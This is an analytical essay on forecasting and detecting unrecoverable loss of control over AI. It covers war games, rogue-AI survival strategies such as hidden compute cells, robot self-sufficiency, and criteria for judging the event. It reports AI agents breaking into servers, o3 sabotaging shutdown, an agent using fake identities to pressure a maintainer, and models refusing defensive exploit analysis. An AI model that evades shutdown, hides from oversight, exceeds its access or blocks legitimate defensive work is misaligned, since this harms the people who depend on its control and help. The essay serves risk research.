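All of these plans depend on a government knowing what it is fighting. RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency, about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, to explore what might happen if a government did not know. Its researchers ran the two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025, with different people each time, and reported on it that October. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. They played the members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security.

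In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening in other countries. The participants did not know who was responsible, and their preferred responses depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
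| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

If the United States blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, it might lose the partner it most needed, because it could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals. Many participants thought an effective response might now be nearly impossible. They said the government had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down infected systems, and they were unsure whether it could shut down so many machines.

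That pessimism is weak evidence about how robust a real AI population would be, because RAND wrote the worldwide spread into the scenario. The disagreement over attribution is more informative, because the participants produced it themselves in all four runs. A week to identify the attacker is also realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended, even though those agents were not trying to frame anyone else.

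The participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. The government could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would give the government more time, but none would remove AIs that had already spread.

### Whether human-level AIs could survive a worldwide effort

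A superhuman AI might defeat any of these responses. The outcome is less clear if the rogue AIs are only about as capable as people. METR's researchers thought it impractical for the authorities to shut down hidden clusters of such AIs, but a concerted worldwide effort would be harder for the AIs to survive.

People who expect the AIs to survive often compare them to insurgents and criminal hackers, which governments have spent enormous sums fighting and have rarely eliminated. Rogue AIs no cleverer than a competent group of people could likewise split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own hardware, money and security habits, so that finding one would not expose the others. Many powerful chips are already scattered around the world with no central record of who has them. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might have looser rules.

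Cells could greatly improve the AI's chance of surviving. For example, if there are 100 cells and the authorities have an independent 95% chance of finding each one, five will survive on average. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

But the chances might not be independent. If every cell runs a copy of the same model, the copies will tend to hide in similar places and make similar mistakes. An investigator who captured one could run it thousands of times to see how it behaves. Human insurgents vary much more, and a captured one can refuse to talk.

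The comparison is also weak because insurgents can live among sympathetic people and recruit more of them, whereas AIs need specialised chips and a steady supply of electricity. Sceptics therefore think governments should focus more on stopping the AIs from buying computing power than on stopping them from earning money, which would be hard. A larger population of AIs could do more work but would be easier to detect. The AIs would have far fewer chips than legitimate companies, which could use newer and better models to hunt them. The AIs' position would probably get worse if governments kept track of each new generation of chips.

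People who expect rogue AIs to survive can reply that companies are easier to restrict, because they have offices and employees. Even a world that had halted its AI companies might struggle to find the last few hidden clusters. But the more careful supporters of this view do not claim that AIs on those clusters could match a well-funded company, or that surviving would be enough for them to take over the world.

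Much depends on controls that mostly do not exist yet. Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as ready to use. They gave their lowest readiness rating, meaning there was no working prototype, to chips that reliably report their own location and to ways of monitoring or restricting home computers. They want international tracking to start soon, because each unrecorded chip makes it harder.

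Human-level AIs that had prepared well could plausibly survive a campaign by the United States alone, since they could move to countries where it had little influence. A sustained effort by all the major powers would be much harder to survive. It might miss a few cells, but they could not rebuild the population without new chips. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case that governments could stop the AIs from growing than that they could find every copy. Their case also requires governments to keep cooperating for years after the danger seems to have passed.

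### Which populations the military could not destroy

Rogue AIs face a trade-off between hiding and fighting. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs with no more than human ability could win if they outnumbered people and controlled more resources. But hundreds of millions of copies would need a large share of the world's data centres, which governments could locate. A few hundred copies could hide much more easily but would have little chance of defeating an army.

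| Population | How people could attack it | Would it meet the military condition? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in a few known data centres | Cut the power or strike the buildings | No |
| Very capable AIs that have only just escaped | Shut down the machines and networks they still depend on | Probably not, if people act in time |
| A swarm of weaker agents on ordinary devices | Repair the security flaws they use and clean the devices repeatedly | Possibly, if they can reinfect devices faster than people clean them |
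| Human-level AIs in hidden clusters in many countries | Search for the clusters and control the supply of chips | Plausibly, if the United States acts alone |
| Human-level AIs running much of the economy from known sites | Cut the power or strike the sites, at enormous cost | Not on the strict reading of "robust" |
| Superhuman AIs with their own industry and advanced weapons | No reliable method known | Probably |

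Probably only the superhuman AIs could both grow and defend themselves in the open. Among weaker populations, those in hidden clusters have the best chance of surviving, because the military would have to find the clusters before it could bomb them. But their chips will eventually fail, and each replacement the AIs buy or steal gives investigators another chance to find them.

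## Whether AI systems could maintain their own power, chips and robots

As long as a rogue AI population relied on people to repair its power lines and make its chips, people could disable it by stopping that work, without having to find or bomb it. This would also do great harm to people, because homes and hospitals depend on the same power grids and chip factories. To protect themselves, the AIs would have to coerce or persuade enough workers to carry on, or do all the work themselves.

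### What self-sufficiency requires

Cotra (2026) described in *Self-sufficient AI* what AIs would need in order to do all the work themselves. By her definition, self-sufficient AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The most urgent task would be keeping the electricity on. The AIs would need robots to maintain power stations, transmission lines, cooling equipment and the data centres that house their chips. If a storm brought down the power line to a data centre, a robot would have to travel to the break and fix it with parts that other robots had made or found in a warehouse.

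The AIs would have longer to solve the problem of chips. If 10% of their remaining chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. The AIs could offset some of the losses by writing more efficient code or training smaller models to imitate them, so that each chip could run more copies. Cotra expects such software improvements to run out eventually, and the AIs would then need new chips to keep growing.

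To make chips, AI systems would have to mine high-purity quartz, manufacture silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines. They would also have to build data centres and power stations to run the chips. Each step depends on a long chain of machines and suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced lithography machines, and its own suppliers are spread across many countries.

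The word "indefinitely" makes the definition even harder to meet. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that the AIs would have to find new sources of energy and raw materials as the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms. They would need new science to do this. She thought their hardware might eventually consist of microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

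Cotra's test sets a much higher standard than surviving a siege. AIs that could keep their power running for ten years but never make an advanced chip would fail it, even though few armies could keep up a blockade that long.

### Why the robots have to be in place already

Under Cotra's definition, AIs that knew how to run every mine and power station would still not be self-sufficient unless the machines to do so were already in place. If everyone died while the power stations still depended on human maintenance, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that they might find some creative solution.

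She considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on deployment, because a definition based only on ability would hide an important disagreement between her and people who think deployment would take decades. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry, since AI companies could buy or replace suppliers that moved too slowly.

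The drawback of the test is that people may not know when AIs pass it. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

### How self-sufficiency relates to loss of control

AIs would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but not to escape human control. In *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a misaligned AI manipulates people into building the infrastructure it needs. The table shows how self-sufficiency and escape from human control can combine.

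| | People control the AIs or could destroy them | Unrecoverable loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **The AIs need people** | Today's AI systems | AIs that have secured a protected supply of human workers by threats, payment or persuasion |
| **The AIs are self-sufficient** | A fully automated industry that still obeys an order to stop, or one that an army could destroy | Cotra's main route, in which AIs own an industrial base and defend it with advanced weapons |

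In January, Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance and unrecoverable loss of control a 0.5% chance. Even if every case of lost control involved self-sufficient AIs, that would leave a 2% chance of self-sufficient AIs that people still controlled or could destroy. Her forecasts therefore imply that if self-sufficient AI existed by the forecast date, there would be at least an 80% chance that people had not permanently lost control.

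### When Cotra and Lee expect it

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of one within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen. The two debated their reasons in a 2026 exchange for the magazine Asterisk.

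Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely, while robots still have difficulty picking something up without crushing it.

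Lee is even more concerned about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. How much this matters depends on who does the repairs. If every robot in a fleet broke down once a week and another robot could fix it in eight hours, the fleet would spend only about 5% of its time on repairs. But if fixing a worn-out motor required a human technician or a part that only people could make, the fleet would soon stop working.

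Lee's other argument is based on how long companies take to expand. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled Starship robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. He doesn't think that required any major breakthrough, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though the company has grown a great deal. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but predicting how long the remaining failures would take to fix proved very hard. Lee therefore expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid robot with a person's abilities and the production of hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

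Lee's examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly when people manage the process and profits are thin, but weaker evidence about a world where AIs far more capable than people design the robots and solve the engineering problems. Cotra assumes big increases in AI's general intelligence, so the examples test only part of her forecast.

Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason was that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. If he is right and AIs would take as long as people, most of their chips could fail before the AIs made any new ones.

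Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating the specialists' work would be profitable. She added that AIs may become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs, so they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee was not sure that automating chip factories would be very profitable. Factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and replacing the remaining staff would save wages but might not speed up production. Cotra argued that the big gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. A shortage of trained staff makes it hard to build factories elsewhere, so automating their expertise could be worth far more than their salaries. Lee agreed that more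 factories would be profitable.

Cotra's argument is strongest for chip factories, where the shortage is obvious. It is weaker for the thousands of more ordinary products that chip factories and power stations also need, because the incentive to automate each one is weaker. She expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these jobs at around the same time, just as language models learned programming, essay writing and conversation at around the same time. Lee expects companies to use cheaper, specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. People would then be far more productive but would still be needed.

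Superintelligent AIs might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggested that they could direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AIs would probably find some solution but thinks it could take decades to develop. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has built such machines or a superintelligent AI.

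### The signs they would watch for

Both forecasters named developments over the next two or three years that would change their minds. Cotra wants to track how quickly robot hands improve and how fast companies produce humanoids, and she would expect AI self-sufficiency to come later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, counting the people, machines and power stations that keep millions of AIs running, and repeat the count over time.

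Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. If robotics progressed rapidly but produced few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would remain essential. He also thinks that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned equipment with, for example, bigger knobs.

The evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on production but is less clear on quality. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint, a market research company, expected humanoid shipments to pass 50,000 that year, about three times the 2025 total.

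Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* (2026) cites figures from the research company IDC that put the average cost of a humanoid robot at $29,600, down from $37,000. The $29,600 figure equals the industry's revenue divided by the number of robots shipped, so it is an average selling price, which could have fallen because customers bought smaller or simpler robots.

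Robot hands may be improving too. AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has produced more than 15,000 of them and now sells one that it says can sense touch over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). The company's chief executive says that robot hands are at a tipping point for widespread use, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. None of these figures measures how long the robots last or how often people have to repair them, which is what Lee most wants to know.

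### Whether the robots of 2026 would be enough

Cotra's 2.5% relied mainly on superhuman AIs quickly learning to run industry with existing machines, including about 10,000 humanoid robots.

The AI systems would have had more robots than she assumed. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports counts for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (IT之家, 2026). If Counterpoint's full-year forecast is right, companies will have supplied about 66,000 humanoids in 2025 and 2026 combined.

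The 66,000 robots could still do only a small share of the work. If each did the work of six people, because it worked day and night and an expert AI directed it, they would replace about 400,000 workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Even if the number is only 10 million, the robots could do about 4% of the work.

A rogue AI population could be much smaller than today's AI industry and require less labour. But its needs would not shrink in proportion, because a chip factory requires most of the same machines and materials whether it makes a thousand chips or a million.

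Most of the robots are also in the wrong places and jobs to keep AI systems running. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026). At 13% of Counterpoint's 22,000, only about 2,900 of the robots went into manufacturing. By comparison, AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 working in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint says humanoids in factories and warehouses are mostly still on trial. Chinese customers bought 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half, so AIs would have to move many of them abroad before the robots could maintain American power stations.

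Other machines would help AIs maintain their infrastructure. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) in 2025. Factories must already have several million robotic arms, which AIs could reprogram. But many arms are bolted to the floor and rely on people to bring them parts, and a drone or a vacuum cleaner could do little to repair a power station.

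The AIs could not have built many more robots in time. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. If AIs automated research in mid-2026, even a factory they started that day would probably not have opened by the end of the year.

Cotra's own numbers also look hard to reconcile. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform every human expert by the end of 2026. If nearly all of her 2.5% for self-sufficiency depended on such AI, her January forecast implied that it would have about an even chance of becoming self-sufficient before the year ended. A few months earlier, she had told 80,000 Hours that superhuman AIs might take a year or a couple of years to control enough machines to make more of themselves, at first by using human labour to build robots. That slower timeline seems more plausible, unless the AIs could invent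 an entirely new way of making things within weeks.

Self-sufficiency matters less for unrecoverable loss of control than it might seem, because AIs could fall well short of it and still have enough power, spare parts and human helpers to hold out for several years. The shortage of robots is a strong reason to doubt that AIs could have done without people by December 2026, but only a moderate reason to doubt that they could have resisted an army.

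### Robots that build robots

Robot numbers could grow much faster if robots built factories that made more robots, a feedback loop that Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes. This loop would probably start later and run more slowly than the software loop in which AIs improve AI. A company can copy a new model millions of times as soon as training ends, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years after the first good one was built. Forethought published the analysis as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

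The explosion would have three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** Workers carry phones or other sensors, and AIs watch what they do and tell them how to do it better. Forethought guesses that better workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. It rounds the total to a tenfold increase.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines take over the remaining physical work. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, as long as the factories together can make every machine they contain.
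3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things, because small objects are quicker to make than large ones.

In the first stage, AIs could already run most of industry while millions of people did the physical work. People could still cut off the AIs' supplies by going on strike, though they might no longer understand the systems that kept them supplied.

Forethought made two estimates of how fast robots could multiply at the start of the second stage. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing used physical capital worth about twice the value it added that year. If factories devoted all this production to making more factories, their number would double in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could make the factories two to four times as productive, which would reduce the doubling time to about a year or less.

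The other estimate asks how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that did six times as much work would earn $240,000, so it could cover a construction cost of $100,000 in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or 5 months

This pace is too fast, because the robots would have to build new factories in weeks instead of years. Forethought adjusts for this and again estimates a doubling time of about a year, though elsewhere in the note it says "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

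The estimates also assume that money can buy whatever the robots need. That is reasonable for an average factory but risky for a supply chain in which one missing part can stop production. If robots could double the number of every type of machine except advanced lithography equipment, there would be more robots without any increase in the output of advanced chips. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment could hold back the rest if it was slow to improve.

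The number of robots would grow faster as they became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If AIs began with 66,000 robots and needed 10 million, the number would have to double a little over seven times. At one doubling a year, this would take about seven years. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, it would take just under five years, or nearly ten if the first doubling took two years. Forethought thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. It points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that physics permits such fast doubling, but not that anyone could build machines that achieve it.

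Denain and Rivière expect that there could be a large number of robots sooner, even without superintelligent managers or robots that build robots. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and demand for them becomes almost unlimited. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million a year is plausible.

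The main obstacle they found is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid in their model needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else used any. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, so they expect supply to grow.

If robots become as capable as people by about 2030, factories could make tens of millions of them by 2036, so manufacturing capacity alone doesn't rule out Cotra's ten-year forecast. Lee's doubts about robot hands, repairs and the last few per cent of every job are harder to answer, because they concern whether the robots will be good enough for anyone to want that many.

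### When AI production could do without people

Cotra also applies her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, which includes chip factories, the companies that equip them, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI.

AI would reach adequacy in production when machines could keep some production going without people. This is almost the same milestone as self-sufficiency, so her forecast implies that it is more likely than not by early 2036. Her spring estimates imply that AI would reach supremacy in research around 2031. She expects those AIs to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks automating production would then mainly mean installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Her dates leave about five years for this before the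 chance of adequacy passes 50%. Parity and supremacy in production would come later.

Greenblatt has forecast a similar but more demanding milestone, parity in both AI production and armed conflict. He gave it a 3% chance by the end of 2026 and 17% by the end of 2028, with a median of late 2034, according to *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary of his post for Redwood Research.

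AIs would reach supremacy in production when people would only get in the way, which is far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks this would require AIs to outdo people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, including mining ore, generating energy and blowing things up. Every country would then depend entirely on automated armed forces, and she thinks AIs could easily take over the world if they wanted to. The US military would hardly be an independent test of whether people could regain control, because it would consist of the same kinds of AI it was supposed to defeat.

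## How anyone could tell that the event had happened

Cotra's definition depends on whether an attack would destroy a rogue AI population. A government could only estimate this, even if it knew how many chips, robots and power stations the population had.

Engineers can estimate what load would break a bridge without breaking it, because people have tested similar beams until they snapped. Nobody has a similar record for rogue AIs. The closest evidence comes from war games, whose designers decide in advance how far the AIs have spread, and from incidents in which the AIs were not trying to survive.

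### What a failed attack would show

An attack on a population of AI agents can fail because the population is robust or because the attackers did a poor job. In July, Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's best models against intruding agents, but the models refused because their safety guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The company then turned to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Without that alternative, it might have taken longer to deal with the agents, for a reason unrelated to their strength.

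How much a failure shows therefore depends on the quality of the attack. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a population is robust, and that a serious attack on a population that is not robust would still fail 5% of the time. If a serious attack fails, the probability that the population is robust rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

If the attack was half-hearted and would have failed half the time anyway, the probability rises only to 18%. Three such failures would raise it only to 47%, or less if the attackers kept making the same mistake.

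An apparent success is also hard to interpret, because dormant copies might restart later.

### Populations that nobody has found or identified

Nobody can attack a population without knowing that it exists. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that people have "no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is" (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). He pointed out that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only because it went looking for them.

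Investigators may also find the AIs without knowing whose they are. According to Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, Hugging Face announced a break-in by an autonomous AI system, and reported it to the police, before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. At that point, Hugging Face could not have told whether a person was directing the agents, and therefore whether they met Cotra's condition that nobody controls them. The officials in RAND's exercise had the same difficulty with a much larger attack.

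Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic cases may often be much easier to detect than milder ones. This is plausible for AIs with their own factories and weapons, which would be hard to overlook, but less so for AIs in hidden clusters, which survive only as long as people don't find them.

### When there is nobody to judge or pay

Many people might be left to judge whether the event had happened, but AIs that could defeat an army could probably also falsify the evidence or intimidate the judges. If the event led to something much worse, there might be no one left to judge it.

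Unrecoverable loss of control over AI is hard to bet on. A prediction market pays out after the event, so traders who expect to lose their money or their lives in a catastrophe have little reason to bet that it will happen, even if they think it likely. The market price would then be too low.

One solution is to pay the pessimist first. A reader of Cotra's January post offered bets of up to $10,000 against short AI timelines and mentioned that Cotra could take out loans. In such a bet, the sceptic might give Cotra $10,000 at once, and she would repay slightly more at the end of the year if the event had not happened.

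For an event this unlikely, the amounts are too small to be useful. At a probability of 0.5%, Cotra would break even by repaying $10,050. A sceptic who thought the probability was 0.05% would break even on receiving $10,005. Their probabilities differ by a factor of ten, but their break-even repayments differ by only $45, while a year's interest on the money at 4% would be $400.

### If people later regain control

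Suppose the US military failed to destroy a population of AIs in December 2026 but succeeded in 2029. Whether the event had happened in 2026 would depend on how the military won. If it used a weapon that nobody had in 2026, the population could have been able to survive everything available at the time. If it used weapons that it already had in 2026, the first campaign was probably badly run, and the event never happened.

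Judges who wait longer will know more. Investigators could study captured copies of the AI and work out what would have stopped them. But forecasters can't use a verdict that stays open indefinitely, so somebody has to choose a date after which new evidence no longer counts.

### False alarms and missed cases

A judge can announce the event when it has not happened (a false alarm) or fail to announce it when it has (a missed case). Each reading of the definition makes some of these mistakes more likely.

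| Reading | Likely false alarms | Likely missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| The military would fail however hard it tried | Attacks that failed because of bad intelligence or weak effort | Populations that nobody attacks or finds |
| An attack would fail or do unacceptable harm | Governments that exaggerate the harm because they do not want to act | Hidden populations |
| People can never regain control | Very few | Nearly all cases, because nobody can confirm "never" |
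| People cannot reliably direct or shut down an AI (the EU code's wording) | Ordinary incidents that people soon contain | AIs that seem obedient because nobody has tested them |

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, counts cases with clear evidence suggesting that an AI schemed or did something related to scheming. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July and more than 1,600 so far that year. In one, an Australian gym member's AI agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. The definition is so broad that anyone who treated these cases as Cotra's event would have raised more than 1,600 false alarms. The observatory also misses cases because it relies on people noticing incidents and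 posting about them on X.

False alarms are a particular problem in forecasting rare events. Suppose judges would recognise the event 90% of the time if it happened, and would wrongly announce it in 2% of the years when it did not. If the true probability is 0.5% a year, they would correctly announce the event in 0.45% of years and wrongly announce it in 1.99%, so fewer than one in five of their announcements would be right.

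Forecasters should therefore want strict rules for deciding that the event has happened. Emergency planners should usually want looser ones, because responding to a false alarm may do much less harm than responding too late.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has designed a warning system for planners. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. It separates indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. There are seven indicators:

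- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to be aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or working with other AIs to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data or human help without permission.
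- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that seemed right in training but causes harm in new situations.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less aligned while in use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found indications of all seven. For example, when Palisade Research tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model in the middle of a task, the model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials.

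The warning level depends on how common, serious and concentrated the indications are. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | Nobody has observed any indications |
| 1 (low) | Indications appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Several research findings point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in production |
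| 3 (high) | Production incidents follow a consistent pattern, two or more indicators occur together, or the behaviour becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 (severe) | Production incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm; or AIs can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
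| 5 (emergency) | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work and there is large-scale harm; or an AI has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects that spread through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. The incident that worried it most happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer saw through the attempt and refused.

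The think tank counted three indicators in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in one case is one of the triggers listed for Level 4. Level 2 is still defensible if a case has to meet the whole list, because the British institute found no evidence of harm, but the wording does not make clear whether it has to. Level 3 is also arguable, because the incidents at different organisations all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. Two careful people could therefore apply the table to that summer's incidents and disagree by a level or two.

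The levels are also a poor guide to whether Cotra's event has happened, because they mostly measure behaviour and harm. An AI that disrupted hospitals and power stations for three days could reach Level 5 even if engineers then deleted it. A robust population of AIs that nobody had noticed would not raise the level. The scheme includes a threshold beyond which people cannot make the systems safe "without destructive measures", but crossing it would not mean that Cotra's event had happened, because the destructive measures might work.

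The levels may still be useful as a warning. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that there may then be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it.

### Three ways to write the rules

Under the simplest rule, the event would have happened if a government publicly declared that it was trying to destroy a population of AIs and the population was still running after a set time. This rule relies on a real attack instead of a hypothetical one, but it misses any population that no government attacks or that a government attacks in secret.

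The length of the period matters too. In July, OpenAI shut down the last version of its model, which had been overlooked, ten days after the alert. Under a one-week rule, that version would have counted as surviving the company's effort to shut it down. A period of several years would avoid such mistakes but make the forecast almost useless for deciding what to do next.

A panel of experts could judge populations that nobody had attacked, and might see secret evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what its agents had done. But METR's review was brief and answered only a specific set of questions. A panel deciding whether an army would fail would need much more time and access.

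The verdict could also depend on which experts are chosen. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and highly accurate general forecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

Organisers could at least reward panellists for careful work. In reciprocal scoring, they divide forecasters into two groups, and each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, so organisers can award them without knowing the true answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both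 groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive.

The method has weaknesses that would matter here. If everyone expects everyone else to be lazy, they can all give the same careless answer and win. The researchers' remedy is to recruit people with strong records who know that at least some of the others will work hard. Private information is harder to deal with, because forecasters have a reason to ignore anything the other group does not know. In a large group, somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.90^50, or about 0.5%. But this does not help with military secrets, which most panellists would have no chance of finding.

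Forecasters could replace the single yes-or-no question with a scale based on the largest shutdown effort the AIs have survived: one company's, one government's or an international coalition's. The lowest level is the easiest to observe. METR found that rogue deployments in the spring of 2026 could not have survived a high-priority shutdown by the company, which would put the AIs of that time below the lowest level.

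A ladder also helps forecasters find where they disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that a population will be able to survive a determined effort by a company, and a 10% chance that such a population could also survive the US military. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. Another forecaster might agree about the company but give only a 1% chance for the military, for a total of 0.05%. They can then set aside AI companies' security and discuss what armies can do.

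But AIs don't have to go through these stages one at a time. In Cotra's main scenario, they could go from obeying a company to defeating an army within months, leaving little time for anyone to observe the stages in between.

### A sample set of criteria

The rules could combine a period of failed effort with a panel:

1. By the deadline, a set of AI systems is running, and none of the people or organisations that own, operate or use the systems can make them all stop.
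2. Within 30 days after the deadline, the US government has publicly declared that its armed forces are trying to destroy or recapture the systems.
3. Ninety days after the declaration, the systems are still running, or they restart before the panel rules.
4. At least five of seven experts, whom the organisers named in advance, find that the effort was serious and that a longer one with the same means would probably also have failed.
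5. The panel rules within a year of the deadline, and nothing that happens later changes the verdict. If the panel cannot meet, the question is void.

The contained company incident is easy to judge. In July, OpenAI could stop its agents by ending its own tests, so they do not meet the first rule. Observers could not have applied that rule while Hugging Face was still looking for the intruder's owner, but the panel has a year to establish the facts.

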